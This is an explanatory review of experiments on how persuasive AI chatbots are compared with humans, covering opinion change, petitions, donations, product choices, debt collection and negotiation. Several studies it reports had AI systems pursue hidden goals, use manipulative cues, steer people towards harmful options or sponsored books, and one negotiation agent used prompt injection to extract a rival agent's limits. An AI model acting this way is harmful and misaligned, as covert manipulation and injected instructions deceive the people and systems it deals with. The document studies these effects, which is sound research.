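Neither of these studies compared AI with human persuaders in the same experiment. Earlier comparisons had mostly found the two about equally persuasive. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang found that AI was no more persuasive than human communicators on average. The meta-analysis covered early systems, and much of the later work that found parity compared single written messages, in which a chatbot cannot respond to objections.

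By early 2025, comparisons between AI and human persuaders had begun to favour AI. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans for an online two-choice quiz. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The most successful human persuaders could earn a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. Claude got people to choose its answer more often than the humans did, whether the answer was right or wrong. Quiz takers could also win money for correct answers, so following a misleading persuader could cost them money, and their choices are therefore better evidence of persuasion than ratings on an opinion scale. But the human persuaders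 were ordinary survey participants with no special skill.

Professional advertisements are a harder standard. In an August 2025 experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared four models with a campaign video on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their residents. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3 on average. An earlier experiment in a similar setting had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models may well be more persuasive. But the video lasted under a minute, while the chatbot wrote over 600 words in a typical conversation, so part of the models' advantage may come from having more time with people.

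*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the hardest test so far, because the human persuaders had the same format and topics as the AI and strong incentives to win. In the first of its studies, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions. A website then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, and they chatted for a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders used the prompt about facts and evidence that had worked best in the Science study, and across the first three studies they included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

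The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders from several groups. They ran a three-week, four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy positions by vote and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. For the third study, they hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. All the groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

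| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The two columns in each row add up to the AI's own effect, just under 13 points. Debaters were almost twice as effective as laypeople, so selection and training did make humans better persuaders. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

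Group averages might hide a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers estimated each person's effect separately. The best was a debater at 9.9 points, four below the AI. Each estimate rests on roughly ten to thirty conversations, and the statistical method pulls such noisy results towards the group's average, which would understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without that correction. Three of 318 estimates were then clearly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 if the humans were exactly as good as the AI, so the study did not identify anyone who could reliably beat it.

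The lead also held on all ten policy positions, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand, and much larger among those who initially disagreed with the position than among those who already leaned towards it.

### Why the AI did better

The human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on information. A good human approach might still exist, so the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters and tried to teach them what the AI did. Over two sessions of four hours, the debaters could talk with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also stop an old conversation at any point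 and see what the AI would have written next.

After the coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same study, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it uses the average for AI across all three studies.)

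In the first study, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then tested a version of the AI that had to keep its messages to roughly the debaters' length and wait about 92 seconds before each one appeared. Its measured lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

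So the AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time available, and humans could match it when it had to write as they do. A typist who could produce a well-informed 300-word reply in one second might be just as persuasive. Outside an experiment, an AI doesn't have to wait a minute and a half to reply, so it keeps this advantage wherever the other person is willing to read long messages.

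The design leaves some doubt about the exact cause. The researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's messages together, so we can't tell how much each mattered. The handicapped AI also kept people talking longer than the coached debaters did, for 6.4 exchanges against 4.7. Multiplying by message length gives about 350 words per conversation for the AI and 280 for the debaters, so the AI still wrote more. The website's rules may also have slowed the humans down. To keep out AI-written text, the site blocked pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared paragraphs would be faster.

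The researchers again attribute the difference to claim density. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the handicapped one about 12. People rated the handicapped version about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell about half as much. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect. The relationship flattens as the number of claims rises, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 is associated with about as much extra persuasion as an increase from 20 to 40. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect an advantage from being an AI.

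However, the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. A rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the debaters made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and between 4 and 5 afterwards. The handicapped AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only as persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they did something else well that the count misses. The researchers' analysis offers weak support for this. When it included the handicapped AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, although that difference could be due to chance.

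Chen and colleagues used the same prompt about facts and evidence as the Science study, but it made no difference to the models' average effect. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, and developers can't assume that a result for one company's models will hold for another's.

Even if more claims do persuade people, the experiments cannot show why. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. This last explanation would be more worrying than the second, because readers would be swayed by the length of the list rather than by learning something relevant.

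Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, which favours the less flattering explanation. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt that their partner had lied, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. These results count against Mercier's argument that people check what they hear against what they already know, although participants in an online chat about policy have little prior knowledge to check against and nothing to lose by being wrong.

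### How long the effect lasts

People who change their opinion during a conversation may change it back the next day. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained when participants were contacted again a month later. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after roughly six weeks.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers a much longer period. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three studies rated the same policy positions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

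Because the effect fades, a campaign conversation on the eve of a vote could keep most of its effect until people vote, while one in spring would have little effect left by November. None of these studies tested whether a second conversation about the same position, shortly after the first, would stop the decline.

The researchers argue that an effect that lasts for months can't just be participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear. That is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but some of the 11 points that vanished may still have been politeness. Participants who have just spent a quarter of an hour with a friendly, well-informed partner may give a more generous rating than they would a week later. People who talked with human persuaders had the same reason to be polite, so politeness would distort the comparison between AI and humans less than the size of either effect.

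People may also argue back less against an AI. The researchers suggest that its long, rapid messages may have left participants less opportunity to question its claims than the humans' short, slow ones did. Psychologists have generally found that opinions people adopt without much thought fade sooner than those they have considered carefully. If the AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did, but it kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. Both figures are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people adopted opinions from the AI with less thought.

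People can resist a chatbot's persuasion if they have a reason to. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less able to change the minds of those who had first read a short message saying that it was biased against their side. Research cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that labelling a message as AI-written does not have this effect. People appear to become guarded when they think the chatbot is an opponent, and many users have no reason to think that of the assistant they use for recipes and spreadsheets. The warning also made people less likely to accept a correction, so a general distrust of chatbots would make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

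### Who took part, and in what setting

Everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer. In the comparison with experts, participants received about £12 an hour, and many came back for several sessions. The AI's advantage was just as clear in their first session, and it held in 45 of the 49 groups the researchers examined, which were defined by age, politics, personality and other traits. The experiments did not include people who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger online. Such people are certainly harder to reach and may also be harder to persuade.

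The setting also suited the AI. Canvassers normally talk to people in person and debaters train for speeches, but both had to type, in a format that language models are built for. Humans might do better in speech, because a voice or a face might help them build trust and an AI can't speak 300 words in a second. But earlier research found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, so the difference may be small. The researchers add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested.

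The participants and persuaders were also strangers to each other. Much real persuasion happens between people who already know each other, as when a doctor messages a patient or a friend asks whether you have voted yet. An AI that on average beats ordinary strangers by eight points, and elite debaters by nearly five, might still be less persuasive than a friend or relative. Participants also didn't have to do anything after a policy debate, so the same researchers ran a fourth study about giving money to charity.

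## Experiments on getting people to act

The AI's instructions for that charity study drew on earlier experiments in which several of the same researchers tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign petitions. Those experiments also measured opinions, so they show whether opinions and signing change together.

### Signing a petition

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 14,779 UK adults for two studies, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. Each study used eight real petitions, including one calling for seats in parliament to match votes and another against the suffering of mother pigs. About four-fifths of the participants chatted about a petition with an AI instructed to get them to sign it without revealing that aim. The control group chatted about a neutral subject, such as recycling or fluoride. Conversations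 averaged five exchanges and seven minutes.

The researchers counted participants as having signed the petition only if they completed the form, not if they just said yes. Participants had to open a separate web page, enter their first name, surname and email address, accept email updates from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button. They could give up at any point. The details went to the real petition site and the researchers did not store them, so some people may have given an email address they never read.

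The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The control group had the same chance to sign but received no appeal, and a leaflet or a volunteer would have gained some signatures too. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the AI's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the earlier studies varied a lot.

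The second study found a larger effect, perhaps partly because it used new instructions designed to produce action. But it also reused one set of instructions from the first study, which told the AI to give facts about the issue, and the effect of that set rose too, from about 12 points to 16.2. Newer models, different petitions or chance may therefore explain more than half of the increase.

Participants in the first study could also help the organisation in other ways. They could give away some of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked with the AI gave 8p more on average, or 4.9% of the bonus. They could also click the screen up to 100 times, raising 3p for the organisation with each click. The AI group averaged 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p. This is the weakest result, because the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero when a petition about child poverty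 was excluded. Participants could also redirect the money they had raised to another charity, and the AI group was 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was. In the second study, participants chose where 25p of the researchers' money should go, and the AI raised the share who picked the petition's organisation by 6.1 percentage points.

The AI was told to get a signature and may never have asked for money or clicks. The small results for money and clicks therefore may not mean that AI has less influence when an act takes more effort or money.

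### Why changing minds may not be enough

The chatbots' effects on people's opinions were only weakly related to their effects on signing, though the two should rise together if chatbots get people to act by first changing their opinions. The first study tested 15 versions, combining five models with three types of instruction. Across them, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18.

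These correlations compare versions of the AI, not people, so a person's opinion may still affect whether they sign. The correlations are also imprecise. With only 15 versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies, from about −0.6 to 0.8. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the two effects go together, but they could easily have missed a moderate link.

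Their results on information are more convincing. The versions that participants said taught them most also tended to change opinions most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. The small set of versions was enough to reveal a strong relationship between learning and opinion change, but no such relationship appeared with signing.

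Telling the AI to give facts about the issue, which raises the density of factual claims, increased support for the petition the most but raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A combined strategy, which let the AI choose among all the techniques, raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and where they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge raised it by 20.6. The other strategies appealed to emotion, future regret, people's image of themselves as someone who acts on their values, or evidence that individual actions make a difference.

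Even the least effective strategy for getting signatures worked well. The strategies' effects on opinion varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, while the best strategy for getting signatures was only about 50% more effective than the worst. Much of the effect on signing may have come from something all the conversations shared, such as several minutes of attention to a cause followed by a direct request.

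The AI also changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. The researchers checked that this was not just because supporters' ratings had little room to rise. Someone who already objects to how farms treat pigs doesn't need more facts about it, but may never have got round to signing anything. Political scientists call getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. By the same logic, an AI agent that needs a parcel carried would do better to find a neighbour who is willing to help than to try to persuade one who isn't.

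Chatbots did little to mobilise supporters in the election experiments, but those participants rated how likely they were to vote at a later date. By contrast, signing a petition took about a minute, and the researchers offered the form right after the conversation.

### Raising money against professionals

The AI had beaten debaters and canvassers at changing opinions by making more claims than they could. If claims do little to get people to act, that advantage might disappear when the goal is action. The fourth study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this with donations to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco UK who knew the cause well. Their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes for the best results.

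The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, one of the strategies from the petition experiments. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, 2,888 participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. They included a control group who had chatted about something else.

The bonus was £1, so each percentage point of it is a penny. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6p per person over the control group and the AI raised them by 21.3p, a lead of 14.7p. Most of that lead came from larger gifts. The AI's donors gave an average of 12.9p more than the canvassers' donors, and the share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI.

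Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on seven kinds of appeal. The largest gap, 15 points, was for helping them form a plan to act. The AI had been instructed to emphasise what donations achieve, but the gap for that appeal was smaller, at 10.3 points. The researchers caution that people who feel convinced may rate their partner higher on everything. The canvassers again had to type, so the result doesn't show that an AI would beat canvassers who talk to people on their doorsteps.

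About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The AI's lead was 1.4p, with a margin of error of 3.6p. It matters less that the effect fades for a donation than for an opinion, because the charity keeps the first gift, but there is no sign that a single conversation turned people into regular donors.

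Donations from a £1 stake are better evidence than ratings on a scale because participants give up real money, but they don't establish that people would give £50 from their own bank account or sign up for a monthly payment. The money was a bonus that participants had only just earned, and some may have given 20p out of politeness, just as others give polite ratings. The researchers themselves call the donation "low-stakes". Getting people's attention also cost money. At about £12 an hour, ten minutes of a participant's time cost £2, roughly nine times what the AI's appeal added to the average donation.

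### Does manipulation get more people to act?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared honest appeals with manipulative ones, which none of these donation or petition experiments did. For each of three subjects, policy, finance and health, they compared one-sided cards with two versions of Gemini, one told to use manipulative cues and one given only a hidden goal.

In the finance studies, participants thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a sum in pounds or rupees) between a steady fund and a risky one, and the AI argued for one of the two. They then received a small extra bonus, $1 in the US. They could keep it or stake it on their plan, which might double it or lose half of it. In the health studies, participants compared two invented food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred.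 The table gives the share of people who took each action, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Action | Cards | AI with hidden goal only | AI told to manipulate | Clear difference between AI and cards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | Yes |
| Give part of a bonus to a political non-profit | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Ask to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
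| Stake a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% | Yes |
| Ask to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Give up part of a bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

The two versions of the AI had nearly the same effect on every action, although one was more prone to manipulate. The manipulative version did change some opinions more. In the health studies, when it argued against the supplement people first preferred, 55% of them switched, compared with 41% for the other version and 46% for the cards.

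None of the cues that came up often enough to analyse was clearly linked to action. Opinions changed less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those with attacks on an out-group or attempts to sow doubt about other sources. A model may appeal to guilt more often when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires.

The finance results again show that opinions moved more than actions. Among people whose first choice of fund matched the one the AI or cards favoured, 17% of card readers moved much further towards it, compared with 42% and 49% of those who talked with the AI. Yet the AI raised the share who staked their bonus only from 52% to about 60%. Even that increase may not come from the AI steering people towards a fund. People staked the money on whatever plan they had settled on, and talking a plan through for five rounds could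 make anyone more confident in it.

The AI was weakest on health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. The researchers think this may reflect Gemini's built-in caution on medical topics. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also more persuasive than the cards on other subjects. People in India took more of the actions on policy and health than people in Britain or America, even though their opinions strengthened less. That comparison includes people who only read cards, so these differences between the samples don't show that the AI's influence varied by country.

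Sabour and colleagues reported much larger effects among 233 people, but the participants had nothing at stake. They imagined three situations involving either money or personal conflict, and rated four options for each before and after talking with an AI. One option was best, and the others were harmful, such as an excessive purchase or a habit of blaming oneself. One AI tried to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

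In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative AI and 13% with the helpful one. In the financial situations, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative AIs and roughly a third with the helpful one (the paper gives 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results). The list of tactics made little difference, which fits the DeepMind finding that a hidden goal is enough. At least three-quarters of participants with a manipulative AI still found it helpful.

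People choosing an imaginary product have no money to lose and no way to look it up, so they have little reason to reject the assistant's advice. The experiment shows that people can fail to notice bad advice, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with their own money.

### Steering a choice between products

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

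| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | Not given |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | Not given |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | Not given |
| Chatbot told to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% |

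Putting sponsored books first had little effect, but a chatbot that argued for them nearly tripled the share of people who chose one, compared with the search page. The five models tested, from American and Chinese companies, did not clearly differ. The 5.7-point reduction from labelling could be due to chance.

The chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, but people chose those books most often when the chatbot also described the alternatives flatly or raised doubts about them. The models chose their own tactics, so this correlation doesn't prove which tactics worked. A lukewarm description of a rival book would not match any of the eight manipulative cues counted in the DeepMind studies, so counting those cues could miss a tactic that may affect people's choices.

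Salvi and colleagues then offered participants $1 instead of the book. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers argue that the chatbot must have created real conviction, because people who had merely been pushed into a choice would have dropped it for the cash more often. But the low value participants placed on the books would explain the result at least as well. Most valued the book they had picked at less than $1, so they had little to lose by letting a chatbot choose. The AI changed which book they took but did not clearly make them more willing to give up money for it.

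When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop could be chance. A few people minded the steering enough to change their decision, but most who had kept their book chose to keep it again.

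### A costlier act

Repaying a debt is a bigger commitment than signing a petition or giving up part of a £1 bonus. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both humans and a voice AI to phone people who had missed a payment. The lender randomly split some new cases into two halves. The AI called one half for the first few days before humans took over, and humans called the other half throughout.

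By the fifth day after the missed payment, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. After humans took over its cases, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, then barely narrowed further over the next 11 months.

The lender also permanently assigned nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with those just above it, and estimated that the AI collected 9 percentage points less than humans after about a month and 5 points less after a year.

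Promises may explain part of the difference. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. People may feel less bad about breaking a promise to a machine. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled humans did, but made 80% fewer sales if they said at the start that they were AI. In the Save the Children study, participants did not know whether their partner was human, so the AI may have avoided this drop.

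The debt results are a poor guide to current models. The lender's largest upgrade to the AI came in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the AI's calls were shorter and less varied than human ones. Human callers also phoned borrowers almost one more time a day, which may account for part of the gap in repayments. Every borrower in the comparison got calls, so the experiment shows that the AI did worse than humans but not whether its calls worked better than no calls. Both kinds of caller warned of the consequences of default, so repayment wasn't purely a response to persuasion.

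### From free choices to real costs

The next table ranks the main acts by how much the person gives up, from least to most. The order is approximate because time and privacy have no fixed monetary value.

| Act | Cost to the person | Effect of the AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in an imagined conflict | None | 42% of choices switched to a harmful option, against 13% | Helpful AI |
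| Choosing a free e-book | Perhaps a less suitable book | +38.8 points | Search page |
| Clicking for a charity | Up to 100 clicks | +2.3 clicks | Neutral chat |
| Signing a petition | A minute or so, an email address and later emails | +12.8 and +19.7 points | Neutral chat |
| Staking a bonus on an investment | A possible loss of half the bonus (50 cents in the US) | +8 to +10 points | One-sided cards |
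| Giving from a £1 bonus | Up to £1 | +21.3p | Neutral chat |
| Giving from a bonus of 50p to £4 | Up to £4 | +8p | Neutral chat |
| Repaying a small overdue debt | The missed payment, on a debt of about $42 | 5 to 9 points less repaid | Human callers |

The effects don't fall steadily as the cost of the requested action rises, but the experiments differ too much to show whether cost matters. In one, an AI that had asked for a donation raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21p. In another, AIs that had asked for a signature raised donations by 8p, from bonuses that were larger on average. The two experiments also used different models, charities and participants. A fairer test would have the same AI ask similar people for £1, £10 and £100.

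All the clear successes in the table cost people a few pounds at most. Hackenburg and colleagues name vaccination, diet and news habits as acts that still need testing, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adds votes and large or recurring donations. Researchers cannot test every act, because they cannot ethically talk people into serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues kept the possible losses small for that reason.

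There is also little evidence on whether AI can get people to act outside paid studies. Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial measured only opinions, though it treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as if it were a vote. Quiet persuasion shifted this hypothetical vote by 1 point, which could be chance, while one open conversation in a survey shifted it by 21 points.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people act after a delay, but this gap is easier to fill. People could complete every action in the table, apart from repaying debts, on a screen within minutes of the conversation. Someone asked to carry a parcel across a city has to remember the request, leave home and not change their mind on the way. Psychologists developed the planning technique used in the petition experiments to help people act on their intentions later, but the AI used it to get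 signatures on a form that appeared straight after the chat. Researchers could easily test whether an AI's influence lasts long enough to get someone out of the house by asking participants to post a letter the next day.

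## Bargaining tests and real deals

People in the petition and charity experiments got nothing in return for doing what the AI asked. An agent that bargains offers something, so it only has to find terms that the other person prefers to no deal, rather than win them over to a cause.

### What skill can win

Suppose a seller will take no less than £400 for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than £500. These are their walk-away values, and any price in between leaves both of them better off than no deal. At a price of p, the seller gains p − 400 and the buyer gains 500 − p. The two gains add up to £100, so skill affects only how they divide that £100. A brilliant seller might get £495 and a poor one £405, but neither can get £510, because the buyer would do better to leave.

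To get more than £500 for the same bicycle, the seller has to change what the buyer believes about it or about the alternatives. Perhaps the buyer's limit is £500 because a nearby shop sells a similar bicycle for that price. If the seller says the shop has sold out, the buyer may be willing to pay up to £600. If the shop has sold out, this is persuasion and the buyer is better informed. If it hasn't, this is manipulation, and a buyer who pays £560 loses £60 by not going to the shop.

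The seller could also add something to the deal, such as delivery. If delivery costs the seller £20 and is worth £50 to the buyer, including it raises the seller's minimum to £420 and the buyer's limit to £550, so they have £130 to divide instead of £100. Negotiation researchers call increasing the total "creating value" and taking a larger share of it "claiming value".

Bargaining is a limited route to influence. If the other person understands the deal, even a perfect bargainer can only push them to the point where they are no better off than without it. An AI agent can't bargain an engineer into handing over a password if the engineer wants more for it than the agent can offer. But this limit protects people less when their alternatives are poor. Someone stranded at night might pay £500 for a bicycle worth £100, even if the seller is honest.

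Repeated dealing also loosens the limit. A buyer who expects to gain £50 on each of the next ten purchases has a reason to accept a £20 loss today. A firm that buys everything from one seller for years may lose touch with other sellers, which worsens its walk-away value. But a long relationship gives people time to discover lies, so a seller who wants to keep a customer has more reason to be honest.

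### A tournament between AI agents

In the largest bargaining test so far, AI agents negotiated only with each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for the agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job contract or the price of a table or chair. The study appeared in the journal PNAS in June 2026.

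GPT-4.5 scored each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, warmer agents earned more for themselves, created more value and left their counterparts more satisfied, because they reached deals more often. But in the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones.

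Dominant agents claimed more of the value when they reached a deal, but their negotiations ran longer and failed more often. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and gains £45 from each deal, while a dominant one reaches a deal in 70% and gains £55. The warm agent averages £40.50 per negotiation and the dominant one £38.50.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes "Therapist 2.0", a competition entry told to build rapport above all and then use everything it had learned to get the best deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value. "The Art of the Deal", an agent told to be ruthless, did badly because other agents kept walking away. But contestants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may have written better instructions in other ways, so the competition can't show how much of the advantage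 came from warmth itself.

One of the most successful tactics would probably not work on people. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its counterpart what looked like a technical instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. This is prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in a message so that an AI system follows them. An agent that complied revealed its walk-away value, and a seller who knows the buyer's £500 limit can hold out for £499. The researchers note in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate.

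It's less clear whether the results on warmth apply to people. AI agents also provided the satisfaction ratings, which had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings in a check. That correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in people's ratings, though Vaccaro and colleagues take it as a sign that the findings generalise. The overall winner, "NegoMate", may have had an advantage that does carry over. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it worked through its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. Human negotiators know they should prepare like this but seldom have time to do it for every deal.

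### Models against people

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had MBA students at an American business school negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. Each side's private instructions set what every possible deal was worth to it, and the two sides had six rounds of messages to agree.

In the first case, students sold a property to GPT-5, and the price was the only issue. Across the 68 sessions in the main analysis, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain. In the bicycle example, a buyer who took that share would pay about £440, £10 less than an even split. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of its lead may have come from that role.

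The second case was a job offer with several terms to settle, which let the two sides trade concessions. The students took 53.8% of the gain, but the analysis covered 40 sessions, so their lead could be due to chance. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had added software that made it track the other side's wishes and plan each round.

Models sometimes found better deals for both sides than people did. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the greatest possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%, or 90.3% with the planning software. An agent that spots such trades can get people to agree by offering them more, without outwitting them.

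*LLM Rationalis?* compares people with four language models and gives a less favorable account of the models. People adjusted to how much bargaining power they had, while the models held extreme positions whatever the circumstances, and more capable models did not negotiate better. That last finding is hard to reconcile with PieArena, in which some models clearly outperformed others and GPT-5 was the strongest at haggling over a price. The two projects used different models and tasks, so the weakness may be real but not apply to every newer system.

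In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), Qian, Zhu and colleagues from Google DeepMind and academia compared people with models in a trading game, but never had them play each other. The 216 human players, all Americans, played in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while other colours were worth between 10 cents and $1, depending on the player. Players didn't know each other's values. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another valued it at 90, a sale from the first to the second would make them 70 cents better off in total. Each player made three offers, without any conversation, and kept their gains in real money.

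The researchers then ran the same games with groups of language models and groups of statistical agents, which were programs written for this game that estimated other players' values from the offers they accepted or refused. In the version with three colours, people and GPT-4o did about equally well, achieving 59% and 62% of the greatest possible gain. The statistical agents did best, with 74% to 80% across the three versions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst, with 42% to 45%.

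People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it requested, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. The statistical agents asked for more than they gave and had many offers refused. These totals show how much each group gained together, not who would win if the groups played each other. An aggressive human could probably have done well against GPT-4o, since the model gave away so much. Both language models date from 2024, and GPT-5's results against the students suggest that newer ones do not always concede so easily.

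### Why people turn down money

In the DeepMind game, only the value of the chips mattered. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested whether people also care who gets the other share. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants played ten rounds in which two players divided 100 points, each worth 40 yen. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused it, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, they made a final offer. If the final offer was refused, both players got nothing. Each delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second's by 0.4.

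Players who cared only about their own money could work out the opening offer by reasoning backwards:

1. In the final stage, the second player would accept almost nothing, so the first could keep about 100 points, worth 36 after two delays.
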